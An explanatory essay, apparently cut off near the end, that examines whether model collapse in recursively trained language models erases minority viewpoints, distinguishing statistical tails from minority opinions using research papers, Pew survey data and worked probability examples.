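# Are Minority Viewpoints the Statistical Tails That Model Collapse Erodes?

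## What model collapse is and how it came to be about minorities

Model collapse is the degradation of generative AI models that train repeatedly on material that earlier models produced. Computer scientists in Britain and Canada named the effect in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, having first called it "model dementia". Developers gather training data from the web, so future models will learn partly from the output of current ones, and errors could build up from one model to the next. On the standard account, rare material disappears first. Many writers have concluded that model collapse erases minority viewpoints. Their argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that a minority's viewpoints are rare material of this kind.

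### A language model as a probability distribution

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT* has a good example: from its training data a model picks up how often "president" goes with "Obama", with "Trump" and with "Hair Club for Men". Multiply these probabilities along a whole text and the result is the probability of that text:

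p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

A language model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could produce. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A token with probability 0.2 is drawn about one time in five. Developers often sharpen the distribution by making likely tokens even more likely.

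Training adjusts the model so that it gives real text a higher probability. The usual measure of success is perplexity, which is lower when the model gave more probability, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 34 means the model did about as well as someone choosing at each step among 34 equally likely tokens.

In recursive training, researchers train a first model on human text, sample a new body of text from it, train a second model on that sample, and so on. Each cycle is a round, which is often called a "generation" in papers. In milder forms, the training data for each round mixes the newest model's output with data from the round before and some of the original human text.

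### Early and late collapse

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) distinguished two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it merges different modes (clusters of typical cases) and ends with a distribution that looks little like the original, often with very small variance. The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), kept the definition of early collapse but dropped the merging of modes from the definition of late collapse.

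The tail consists of outcomes rare enough that a sample may well miss them. If each round draws M texts, an outcome with probability 1/M or less will appear at most once on average, and at exactly 1/M it has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all. When an outcome is missing from the sample, the next model has no examples of it to learn from. The larger the sample, the rarer an outcome must be to belong to the tail.

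The preprint lists two sources of error and the *Nature* article lists three. The primary source is finite sampling, just described, which vanishes only as the sample grows without limit. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, with exact fitting and no fresh human data, sampling alone ends with a single outcome holding all the probability. The second source is limited expressiveness, meaning that a model may be unable to represent the data, as when a statistician fits one bell curve to data with two humps. With infinite data and perfect learning, this source adds error only in the first round. The third is imperfect learning, which covers biases of the training procedure and the objective, and would remain even with infinite data and a perfectly expressive model. The three can partly cancel, but the team thinks they more often compound.

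Other researchers have used "model collapse" to mean different things. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. These include any rise in average error on real data, variance shrinking towards zero, the loss of the real data's tail, and the appearance of material that the real data never contained.

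Even in a simple mathematical case, a model can get worse by a sound measure for reasons unrelated to the loss of rare things. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if one fits a bell curve to data, samples from it, fits a new curve to the samples and keeps going, the variance shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this distance grows because the estimated mean drifts away from the original mean, rather than because the tails vanish.

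### The experiment with OPT-125m

The language experiment that made the topic famous used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a corpus of Wikipedia text. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which means they took it with its general training already done and trained it further on the corpus. They did not train models from scratch because, they said, that would emit too much carbon.

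The researchers cut the corpus into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the fine-tuned model each block and had it predict the next 64. The predictions formed an artificial corpus as large as the original, which was used to train the next model. They did this for nine rounds and repeated the whole series five times with different random seeds. They generated the predictions with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step. Unlike plain sampling, this method favours likely text by design. The prompts still came from the original human corpus in every round.

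Fine-tuning OPT-125m on the real corpus lowered its perplexity on the task from 115 to 34. The team reported that the models then lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity when trained with five passes over the data per round and no original text kept. With ten passes and a random tenth of the original data brought back each round, the models got only slightly worse. Schaeffer and colleagues read the published curves as showing perplexity rising, partly recovering, and then levelling off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's.

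The press took more notice of the samples. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits by tail colour. Nearly all text generators repeat themselves to some degree. To rule this out as the cause of the collapse, the team also ran the experiment with a penalty on repeats, and perplexity doubled.

They also had the first model score what its successors wrote. Later models produced more text that the first model rated as highly probable, which fits the idea of early collapse. They also produced more text that the first model would never have written, so the tail of the output grew longer and filled with errors. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that this experiment showed collapse only in the sense of invented material, not in the sense of lost tails. That may be too strict, since the drift towards probable text is at least suggestive of lost tails.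 Neither result shows which rare human texts a late model could still produce.

The experiment measured perplexity on encyclopedia text, and the team did not sort that text by who wrote it or what position it took. A model late in the sequence could have dropped a minority position entirely, or reproduced it as often as before, and the perplexity curves would have looked much the same.

### From tails to minorities

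The link to minorities comes from the preprint's closing discussion. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that models must keep their ability to handle low-probability events if their predictions are to be fair, because "such events are often relevant to marginalised groups". They cited no source for this, although they cited one for the next sentence, about rare events in complex systems. No experiment in the paper bears on the claim either, and it still had no source when the peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature*.

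Taken literally, the sentence is modest and probably true. A rare inherited disease may matter a great deal to one small community, but it doesn't follow that what that community's members write, or think about schools or taxes, is a low-probability event. The popular claim depends on the converse of the sentence, applied to opinions, which the sentence does not mention.

Researchers soon began to connect model collapse to minorities in public. In the University of Toronto article *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn*, published before the model collapse paper was peer reviewed, co-author Nicolas Papernot described a loop in which "you only listen to the majority" and forget what people said less often. Lead author Ilia Shumailov told Scientific American that he expected models to become more biased against marginalized groups.

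He also offered an analogy, which The Hustle's *When AI starts teaching AI models may collapse* reported. A model is given 90 yellow objects and 10 blue ones. Because yellow is more common, the model starts to turn the blue objects greenish, and it eventually forgets that blue ones exist. But ten in a hundred is too common to be a tail. A fresh sample of 100 objects would miss blue altogether only about once in 38,000 tries. The analogy describes a fitting error, in which the model blends two kinds of object that it should keep apart. That could hurt a minority, but it isn't how finite samples lose rare things.

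Discussions of model collapse began to mention viewpoints explicitly when the research was published in *Nature* in July 2024. The journal ran a commentary by Emily Wenger, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Gizmodo's *AI Learning From Its Own Nonsense Might Just Self-Destruct, Experts Warn* quoted her warning that "minority groups or viewpoints will be less represented, or potentially erased". Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* described minority views being whittled down. Shumailov told Gizmodo that early collapse reduces performance on "minority data", and he used the same phrase in Axios' *This is AI's brain on AI* (2024).

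In machine learning, "minority data" can mean the smaller class in a dataset, such as blue objects or hairless cats. In ordinary English a minority is a group of people, and a reader can shift from one meaning to the other without noticing.

Communications of the ACM explicitly linked minorities to the tails, reporting the view of Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford that any minority is "by definition" a smaller part of the data distribution, so losing the tails could make minorities disappear entirely. This popular claim does not follow from the definition. A minority is anything under half, while a tail, in a sample of a million texts, is anything under about one in a million. A group that wrote a tenth of the data would appear in that sample some 100,000 times. Later in the article, Koyejo says more cautiously that such erasure could happen but that nobody has studied it well, and his colleague Diyi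 Yang says there has been very little research on the question.

More careful versions of the claim concern language more than opinion. Leqi Liu of the University of Texas at Austin, in Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, suggests that people from minority groups may express things differently and that such text will show up less and less. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) makes a similar case for multilingual models, arguing that when training data lacks certain linguistic structures, regional or social variants, or cultural references, those forms of expression can drop out of a model's output, and retraining on that output may make the omission permanent. An unusual turn of phrase can be improbable in the sense the theory requires. But dialects and positions can disappear independently, and a model that loses a dialect may still express its speakers' positions in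 blander words.

Even Schaeffer and colleagues, whose paper criticizes loose talk about collapse, repeat the link, writing that the loss of real tail data can disproportionately affect marginalized groups. They cite nine references, eight of which date from 2016 to 2021, before anyone had described model collapse under that name. Those eight can document bias in data and models, but not how recursive training changes it.

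### The argument of Jarvis and colleagues

The fullest statement so far is *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning whose subtitle begins *the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*. The parrot refers to a well-known 2021 critique of language models as systems that repeat frequent patterns without understanding. A table of mechanisms in the paper groups low-resource languages, dialects and marginalized viewpoints as things that "often already occupy low-probability regions of the data distribution". "Low-resource" here describes communities with little data online, or with too little money and computing power to collect data and train models.

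Their case has several parts, and not all of them need the tail.

Each round of training on model output makes already probable text more common, so culturally dominant viewpoints gain on the rest, and language that a movement coined to change minds disappears again. Automatic filters may make this worse by discarding authentic but uncommon usage.

The economic part is about the cost of fresh human text, the obvious remedy for collapse. By one estimate they cite, producing the text for a large model costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as training it. In a theoretical model they work through, cutting the error tenfold means going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 if the data are clean, but to 100,000 if a tenth of the data is synthetic. They acknowledge that the model may be pessimistic. If it is even roughly right, a poor community falls further behind with every round.

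If machine-written text spreads through every community's corpus in proportion to what is already there, all of them would hold the same percentage of it, and Jarvis and colleagues concede that the larger ones might even suffer more at first. But they also think it plausible that the amount of generated text will depend on a community's population, while the amount of human writing online depends on its wealth. A poorer community would then have less synthetic text than a rich one in absolute terms but more as a fraction of its corpus, and would reach severe collapse sooner. It might also feel pushed to publish generated text to stay visible in the combined data, and so contaminate its own corpus.

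This argument is serious for communities and their languages but much weaker for viewpoints. The table cites a source for the erasure of tails but, as in 2023, none for the premise that marginalized viewpoints lie in the tail. The paper includes a preliminary measurement for languages, the perplexity that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gives to sentences in different languages, but has no such measurement for viewpoints. It acknowledges that most experiments so far use theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or high-resource settings, and that collapse may be a symptom of unequal resources and not a cause of further bias. It also notes that a model prompted in a given language probably won't collapse in the same way as one that generates from its own overall mixture of languages.

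Despite this, the premise has continued to spread. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) repeats the argument that marginalized communities often occupy "precisely these underrepresented regions" and so may face collapse earlier and more severely.

### The claim at its strongest, and what would decide it

The claim has no citation but could still be true, and there is a better version of it.

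When few people hold a view, few texts express it. Generated text under-represents it further, partly by chance, partly because developers favour likely words and partly because filters and raters select familiar text. The next model then learns from text in which the view is already rarer. Once the last example is gone, training on generated text doesn't reliably bring the view back, and a small community may not write enough new text to restore it. All this can happen unnoticed while the models still write well and their average scores hold up. Jarvis and colleagues likewise expect the cultural harm in the middle rounds, when models are still good enough to influence the public.

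None of these steps depends on the jackrabbit example, and each is possible. Whether they hold for a particular view depends on questions missing from the slogan.

The thing that might get lost in model collapse could be a text, a view or a group of people. A view is a position on a question, and many different texts can express it. Each of those texts may be extremely improbable even when the view is common.

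Whether a viewpoint is rare depends on which texts are counted. One view on a local water dispute may appear in a third of the texts about that dispute, but both it and the opposing view make up a tiny fraction of a corpus of the whole web.

A minority view's share is the fraction of texts on a question that express it. Model collapse may reduce that share through bias, which consistently pushes it down, or through chance, which can move it in either direction. Both can eliminate the view, but they call for different remedies, and only bias singles out minorities, deliberately or not.

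A view that makes up a third of the output might keep that share but lose most of the reasons, examples and wordings that its holders use.

The severity of model collapse depends partly on how developers generate the text, what they discard, and how much human writing they keep. The OPT-125m models did far better with a tenth of the original data than with none, but a developer who keeps human text in general may still keep very little from a particular minority community.

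Finally, has anyone measured whether minority views become rarer? Perplexity doesn't measure this. A study would have to label the views, track their shares over several rounds of training, and compare the changes with what chance alone would produce.

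## Counting texts, views and people

Whether something is improbable depends on how the possible outcomes are defined. A forecaster may give rain tomorrow a 30 per cent chance and rain starting at exactly 3.14 p.m. almost none, though a single shower could count as both.

The theory of model collapse leaves this choice open. In their simplest proof, Shumailov and colleagues write only of "states", which are the bars of a histogram. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), which also treats finite sampling as a cause of lost tails, suggests thinking of each outcome as a skill needed to solve a problem. The mathematics applies equally well to texts or opinions. But the choice can determine whether a minority view is deep in the tail or nowhere near it.

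### A view is a set of texts

One way to count is to treat each whole text as an outcome. At the first OPT-125m model's mean perplexity of 34, a block of 64 tokens, or roughly fifty words, has a probability of (1/34)^64, which is about 1 in 10^98. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so by the 1/M standard an ordinary sentence or two about church towers lies in the tail of any corpus that anyone could collect. So does almost every other text of that length, apart from things people copy whole, such as prayers and licence agreements. Counted this way, majority views lie in the tail along with minority views.

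Since many different texts can express one view, the probability of the view is a sum:

P(view) = the sum of P(text) over all the texts that express the view

Each term is tiny, but there are so many that their sum can be large. If every text had a probability of 1 in 10^98, then 10^97 of them would make up a tenth of everything the model writes. Similarly, a syndicate that holds a tenth of the tickets in a lottery wins one draw in ten, even though each ticket is unlikely to win. The view's share is P(view) divided by the total probability of all texts on the question.

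Suppose a view has a share of 1 per cent and a developer samples 10,000 texts on the question. About a hundred will express the view, and the chance that none will is less than 1 in 10^43. Hardly any of those hundred will match an earlier text word for word, so the old texts will be lost even though the view survives.

This works only because a language model generalizes. A model that just reproduced the frequencies of whole texts could only repeat texts from its training data, and repeated sampling would soon leave it with very few. Training a language model on a hundred arguments for a position also makes it more likely to produce other arguments for that position. We therefore can't forecast what will happen to opinions by applying the proof about histograms to whole texts.

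The sum depends on a judgement about which texts express the view, and an article that explains a position in order to rebut it is a hard case. It also depends on how narrowly the view is described. "Taxes should rise" may have a large share, "land taxes should rise" a smaller one, and "land taxes should rise to pay for rural buses" a smaller one still. With enough qualifications, any opinion's share falls below 1/M. Some views really are that narrow, such as a doctrine that a single congregation holds and has set down in three documents. The popular claim is right about such views, because a finite sample can easily miss them.

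### People, texts and model outputs

A training corpus is a collection of texts, not a census of people, and some people write far more than others. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* documents one case. Pew surveyed 2,427 American adults with public accounts on Twitter, now called X, and collected the 1.1 million tweets they posted between June 2018 and June 2019. It then compared those who strongly disapproved of President Trump with those who strongly approved of him.

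| What is counted | Strong disapprovers | Strong approvers |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 48% | 29% |
| US adults on Twitter | 55% | 15% |
| Tweets by US adults that mention national politics | 72% | 25% |
| All tweets by US adults | 80% | 11% |

The general public had fewer than two strong disapprovers for every strong approver, but in the full set of tweets the ratio was more than seven to one. A developer who trained a model on all the tweets would use far less text from strong approvers than their share of the population would suggest. A developer who kept only the political tweets would come close to that share, because strong approvers, though few on Twitter, wrote a disproportionate number of the political tweets.

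These figures group tweets by their authors' views, though, and the researchers did not classify the opinions in the tweets themselves. Only 13 per cent of the tweets mentioned national politics. A strong disapprover's tweet about baseball counts towards the 80 per cent, although it expresses no view of the president. The share of texts that express a view can therefore differ from the share written by people who hold it.

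A view's share of the text can also depend on very few people. According to Pew Research Center's *A small group of prolific users account for a majority*, 6 per cent of the adult users wrote 73 per cent of the political tweets, while the median user wrote none. If a few prolific writers leave a site, that share may drop sharply there even though the number of people who hold the view stays the same.

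The balance on Twitter has since changed. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two large national election surveys and weighted users by how often they reported posting. He estimated that Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in posts in 2020. By 2024 the posts leaned modestly Republican, a swing of roughly 50 points, although the users still leaned slightly Democratic. If these survey-based estimates are about right, developers collecting text from the site would have obtained mostly Democratic posts in 2020 and mostly Republican posts in 2024, even though the users leaned Democratic in both years.

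Holders of minority views may also choose to keep quiet. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, studied political forums on Reddit. On one of the largest, r/politics, 74.4 per cent of shared content was liberal, judging by the news outlets members linked to, but only 58.6 per cent of active members described themselves as liberal. The team then asked members of twelve forums about opinions they held and thought acceptable to post. When people believed that most of the forum did not share their opinion, they were not inclined to post it in 72.1 per cent of cases, and they were about half as likely to post as people who felt they were in the majority. The final analysis covers only 58 people, who were answering a hypothetical question. The team was testing the "spiral of silence" theory, in which a view seems rarer than it is, so its holders say less, and it then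 seems rarer still. This loop is much like the one people fear from AI, but it can occur without a language model.

The share of a model's outputs that express a view depends on the training texts, but also on later tuning, the prompt and how the developer samples. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) sets out several standards for how likely each item should be in a list that a model produces, and these can also be applied to views. One standard makes every item equally likely, so two opposing views would each get half the answers. Another makes each item's probability proportional to a weight that suits the task, such as the number of living speakers if the items are languages. For views, the weight could be the number of holders or the number of texts, and the Twitter figures show how much that choice can matter. The weakest standard requires only that every item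 have some chance of appearing. A language model sampled without any cut-off meets it almost automatically, since it gives at least a minute probability to every sequence of tokens. Even a view that appeared in one answer out of ten million would meet this standard, so anyone who says that a view has been erased needs to say how rarely it must appear to count as erased.

In recursive training with no human text added, the number of people who hold a view no longer matters. Suppose 29 per cent of people hold a view and it appears in 11 per cent of a model's answers. The gap may be unfair to them, but it isn't evidence of model collapse, because the model may have copied its corpus faithfully. A fall from 11 per cent over later rounds would be evidence of collapse.

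### Improbable, or far from the centre

The word "tail" has a second meaning, the ends of a bell curve, where the values farthest from the centre are also the least probable. Distance from the centre and improbability go together only when a distribution has a single peak, so many people may hold the positions at either end of a left-to-right opinion scale.

Peterson, a researcher at the University of Poitiers, built a model that uses the second meaning. He was more interested in human knowledge than in AI training. He defines "knowledge collapse" as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, and of what they think is available and worth seeking.

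His model represents the truth as a Student's t-distribution, a single-peaked curve like a bell curve but with somewhat fatter tails. At each step, 25 simulated people each choose to draw a sample from the whole curve, draw a cheaper AI-generated sample, or do nothing. The AI samples come only from the part of the curve within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean (standard deviation measures spread). The 100 most recent samples form the public's picture of the truth. People profit when their sample brings that picture closer to the truth, and they learn from past steps which kind of sample is more profitable. Every ten steps, a new generation takes the current public picture as the full range of knowledge, so the range the AI samples from can narrow.

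Peterson measured the gap between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 if they were half price. People who learned faster about the value of neglected knowledge could offset part of the damage. Without generational turnover, the public picture lost its outer parts but did not keep getting worse.

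Peterson concludes that heavy reliance on AI curtails "the eccentric and rare viewpoints", but most of what his AI leaves out isn't rare. It omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, which is more than two-fifths of the distribution. When he moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, so that the AI left out only about a twentieth, the effect was minimal. The large gaps in his results come from losing common material away from the centre.

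He is open about the status of the curve, which he calls "simply a metaphor", and the AI's preference for the centre is an assumption that he put in. The model is informative about what cheap, centrist information could do to a society. It contains no evidence about where minority opinions lie. Later writers have nonetheless carried the idea over to opinions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) starts from Peterson's definition, which concerns information, and goes on to describe a shrinking set of "points of view". (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the same phrase for a different model, which concerns people's incentives to learn.)

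In many real disagreements, the distribution of opinion has more than one peak. Suppose opinions on a question are placed on a scale from 0 to 10. Nine-tenths of the texts cluster around 3 and one-tenth cluster around 9, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The minority then forms a second peak, lower than the first but just as distinct. The overall mean is 3.6 and the overall standard deviation is about 1.9, so the minority's typical position is almost three standard deviations from the mean. Half of the minority's texts, or 5 per cent of all texts, lie at 9 or beyond, whereas a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about 0.2 per cent there.

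In this example, the middle is the improbable region. Only about 3 texts in 100,000 fall between 5 and 7, so finite sampling would put a compromise position at risk of disappearing long before the minority position. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the loss of tails with a distribution of this shape. It has two equal peaks, at −4 and 4, and its exact centre is about 1,500 times less probable than either peak.

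The two meanings of "tail" lead to opposite forecasts for the invented minority. In a sample of 1,000 texts, about 100 would express its view, so chance alone would hardly ever remove it in one round. A cut like Peterson's, at 0.75 standard deviations from the overall mean, would keep only positions between about 2.2 and 5, deleting the minority at once and leaving most of the majority untouched. Sampling does not discard texts according to their distance from the average opinion, so the second outcome would require a different mechanism. Filters, human raters or a model that blurs two peaks into one might produce it.

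The ends of a political scale can also be well populated. Pew Research Center found that 55 per cent of the most prolific political tweeters placed themselves in the outer parts of an 11-point ideology scale, compared with 28 per cent of users who did not tweet about politics. Törnberg likewise found that people with the strongest feelings for one party and against the other posted most about politics. Moderate views may therefore be scarcer than extreme ones in text from such a site.

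### What fills the tail

Minority views may be common enough that the views themselves are not in the tail, but appear more often in unusual texts. This version of the claim needs a different definition of the tail, because almost every long text is improbable. One could define the tail as texts with perplexity above some cut-off, since perplexity adjusts for length.

P(tail given view), the fraction of a view's texts that lie in the tail, is easy to confuse with P(view given tail), the fraction of the tail's texts that express the view. Shumailov and colleagues' remark that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalized groups is about what the tail contains, so it concerns P(view given tail). Forecasting what will happen to a particular view requires P(tail given view).

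In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts on a question, 900 express a majority view and 100 a minority view. A fifth of the majority texts lie in the tail, as do two-fifths of the minority texts, perhaps because people who hold the minority view write in a less common style. The tail then contains 180 majority texts and 40 minority texts. Minority texts are twice as likely as majority texts to be in the tail, but they make up only about 18 per cent of it. Even if every minority text were in the tail, they would make up only 100 of its 280 texts.

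If a developer deleted the whole tail, 720 majority texts and 60 minority texts would remain, and the minority's share would fall from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent. The share would fall only because a larger fraction of minority texts than of majority texts lies in the tail. If two-fifths of each view's texts lay there, deleting the tail would leave 540 majority texts and 60 minority texts, and the minority's share would stay at 10 per cent.

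## Rare in the whole corpus or rare in its context

The fraction of all the texts in a corpus that express a view is the view's marginal probability, P(view). The fraction within one context, such as a topic, a community, a language or the replies to a prompt, is its conditional probability:

P(view | context) = P(view and context) ÷ P(context)

The bar means "given". A view's share of the texts on a question is a conditional probability, with the question as the context. If one divides a corpus into contexts that don't overlap, the two kinds of probability are linked:

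P(view) = the sum of P(context) × P(view | context) over all the contexts

A view is marginally rare when P(view) is small and conditionally rare when P(view | context) is small. Neither implies the other. For example, a view can be rare in the whole corpus but dominate a small context. The table gives an example of each combination, using invented numbers for a corpus of a billion texts.

| | Common in its context | Rare in its context |
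|---|---|---|
| **Common in the corpus** | "Children should have the measles vaccine": 900,000 of the 1,000,000 texts on the question | "Eating meat is wrong": 100,000 of the 1,000,000 texts on the question |
| **Rare in the corpus** | "Deafness is not a defect in need of a cure": 900 of the 1,000 texts from the Deaf community, and no others | "A week should have ten days": 10 of the 10,000 texts on calendar reform |

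A viewpoint found in a small share of texts can still appear many times in a large corpus. If one text in 10,000 argues against eating meat, a sample of a million texts would contain about a hundred such texts. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) estimates that DCLM, a web corpus that is part of the training data for the openly documented Olmo models, contains about 150,000 book reviews from Goodreads. An opinion found in a tenth of those reviews would appear in 15,000 texts from that site alone.

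Whether a view is conditionally rare depends on the context. The view about deafness appears in 90 per cent of the Deaf community's 1,000 texts, but if doctors, charities and newspapers have written another 99,000 texts about deafness that don't express it, it appears in only 0.9 per cent of the texts on the topic. Jarvis and colleagues similarly point out that a community can be dominant in one dataset and not in another.

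### Which rarity matters for which mechanism

Loss through finite sampling depends on the number of texts that express the view. If a model reproduces its corpus faithfully and a developer samples M texts from it without a prompt, the expected number is M × P(view). For a million texts, that is 900 for the measles vaccine, 100 against eating meat, 0.9 for the view about deafness and 0.01 for the ten-day week. The sample would miss the view about deafness roughly 41 per cent of the time. The view's dominance among Deaf writers would not protect it, because the sample would contain only about one text from the whole community, and the community's minority opinions would tend to disappear along with it.

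The view about meat is in no such danger, even though it is a minority view in the ordinary sense. The view about deafness, by contrast, is the majority view among the people who write most about deafness. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe recursive training as a random walk, in which the model takes a random step each round and a larger sample makes the step smaller. The relevant sample for a view's share is the set of texts on the question, and a much-discussed question has many of them.

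Sharpening works differently, because it acts on the probability of each next token given the text so far. After a prompt about eating meat, the view that it is wrong competes only with other things one might say about eating meat. If that view has one chance in ten, sharpening is likely to make it rarer, whether the corpus held a million texts on the question or a thousand. After an opening in the style of a Deaf community newsletter, however, the view about deafness is the likely continuation, and sharpening would tend to make it even more common.

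Without a prompt, the program also generates the opening. Sharpening then acts on the words that introduce a topic or setting, so newsletter openings become rarer before any opinion comes up. The view about deafness is therefore vulnerable in unprompted text and fairly safe in prompted text, while the ten-day week is vulnerable in both.

Tuning a model with rewards also acts on conditional probabilities. Developers score a model's replies and adjust the model to produce high-scoring ones, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For the best possible result of this procedure, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give a standard formula:

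P_tuned(reply | prompt) ∝ P_original(reply | prompt) × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a tenth of the original replies to a prompt express the minority view, so the odds are 9 to 1 against it, and each of those replies earns slightly less reward than each majority reply. If β times the difference in reward is 2, tuning multiplies the odds against the view by exp(2), or about 7.4, to 66.5 to 1. The view's share falls from 10 per cent to about 1.5. The calculation doesn't use the number of texts that express the view, so a view found in 100,000 texts would fall just as far as one found in ten.

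### Requests as part of the loop

In the simplest theory, each model writes whatever it is inclined to write. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), for example, treats each round's training data as a mixture of two distributions, the human one and the model's own. But hardly anyone generates text from a language model without asking for something. People request a product description or a speech against a new road, and developers who produce synthetic training data usually specify a topic, a language or a persona (a short description of the person whom the model should imitate). The share of a view in the resulting text is then:

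share in generated text = the sum, over kinds of request, of (fraction of requests of that kind) × (how often the replies express the view)

The mix of requests determines how common each topic, language or persona is in the generated text, and the model determines only what the texts in each category contain. If one request in a thousand is about calendar reform, about one generated text in a thousand will be too, even if the topic made up only one in 100,000 texts in the original corpus.

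A request can also name the view itself. Suppose a model argues that eating meat is wrong in 2 per cent of its replies to neutral requests on the subject and in 95 per cent of its replies to people who ask for that argument. A thousand neutral requests would produce 20 such texts. If 100 of the thousand people asked for the argument instead, there would be 113, with 95 from them and 18 from the other 900. That is 11.3 per cent of the replies, slightly more than the view's 10 per cent share of human texts.

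As long as a tenth of requests in later rounds are for the view and the model produces it in 95 per cent of those cases, its share of the generated text cannot fall below 9.5 per cent, even if the model never produces it unprompted again. But in a closed loop, each round starts from whatever share the last one left.

The protection depends on people continuing to make the requests. If a developer has a model write the prompts as well, the mix of requests is also model output and can narrow too. People may also ask for a view less often than they hold it, or never think to ask for one they haven't met. Marginal shares therefore depend in large part on the developers or users who make the requests, and less on the model than they do in the popular account.

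The OPT-125m experiment had some protection of this kind because its human-written prompts kept the same mix of subjects in every round. A continuation could leave its subject, as the one about church towers did, but the next round still began with a human-written passage about church towers.

### Languages in GPT-2

Advocates of the popular claim have tried to measure who is in the tail only in the case of languages. Jarvis and colleagues computed GPT-2's perplexity on sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. English and French sentences had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian ones. When they added generated samples and plotted the perplexities again, all the distributions moved towards lower perplexity and began to overlap, with the largest shifts in Swedish and Polish. They interpret this as a sign that recursive training makes languages more alike and that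 the languages in the tail will disappear first.

The paper's text gives sample sizes of 16,000 original sentences and 2,000 generated samples, but the caption gives 15,000 and 5,000 for each language. The paper describes the result as preliminary and offered only in support of its position.

Perplexity measures a language's rarity only indirectly. The probability of an Albanian sentence is the probability of writing in Albanian multiplied by the probability of that sentence given that the language is Albanian. Because perplexity averages over tokens, the effect of an unlikely language is spread across the whole sentence. If one text in 100,000 were Albanian, that alone would raise the perplexity of a 20-token sentence by a factor of 100,000^(1/20), or about 1.8. Any gap beyond that must come from predicting Albanian badly even after the sentence has begun. GPT-2 probably does so, since OpenAI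 filtered its training data to keep mainly English pages. Its tokens also suit English spelling, which makes comparisons of perplexity between languages even less exact.

The second half of the result is harder to interpret. If the caption is right that the team generated the same number of samples for each language, then the team fixed the mix of languages, and no language's share could shrink. Only the style or quality of the text within each language could change. Adding machine-written sentences to human ones would also be expected to lower perplexity, because machine-written sentences tend to be easier for models to predict, and perplexity can fall further in a language where it starts high. Swedish and Polish, which changed most, are also not obvious examples of languages with little text online. The figure does support a narrower worry, that text generated in a language the model handles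 poorly may differ a good deal from what speakers of that language write.

Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that prompting a model in a particular language changes the prediction. They suggest that this could reduce collapse, but add that steering a model with prompts can introduce its own biases.

Most views lack this protection. An Albanian speaker who asks about taxes in Albanian will normally get an answer in Albanian, because the question shows which language to use. Someone with an unusual opinion about taxes who asks a neutral question gives no sign of that opinion, so the reply will contain whatever the model says by default.

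### Volunteering a view and voicing it on request

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three things a model might do with disagreement: cover the range of views, give a particular view faithfully when a prompt specifies it, and give each view as often as people in some reference group do. A model that does one of these may not do the others. The second matters most for the loop when prompts name the view, and the third when they don't.

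Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, compared the two situations before the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, from *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of prompts built from real user requests. They wrote three versions of each combination, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. They gave the prompts, in Swedish, to six models from six companies.

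With neutral prompts, no model produced a majority of opposing texts on any proposition. But when the prompt called the proposal a bad idea, the models almost always produced opposing text, in 97.0 to 99.3 per cent of cases, averaged over the propositions. They produced supporting text on request somewhat less reliably, in 82.9 to 93.2 per cent of cases.

The contrast is probably weaker than it looks. One of the team's examples of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support. The team warns that the absence of opposing majorities may reflect the wording and choice of propositions. Most Swedes may also oppose some of the propositions, so opposing one isn't necessarily a minority view. The team generated every text at temperature 0, which always takes the most likely next token and is therefore sharpening at full strength. Another model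 classified the replies, and the team had not completed its planned check by human coders.

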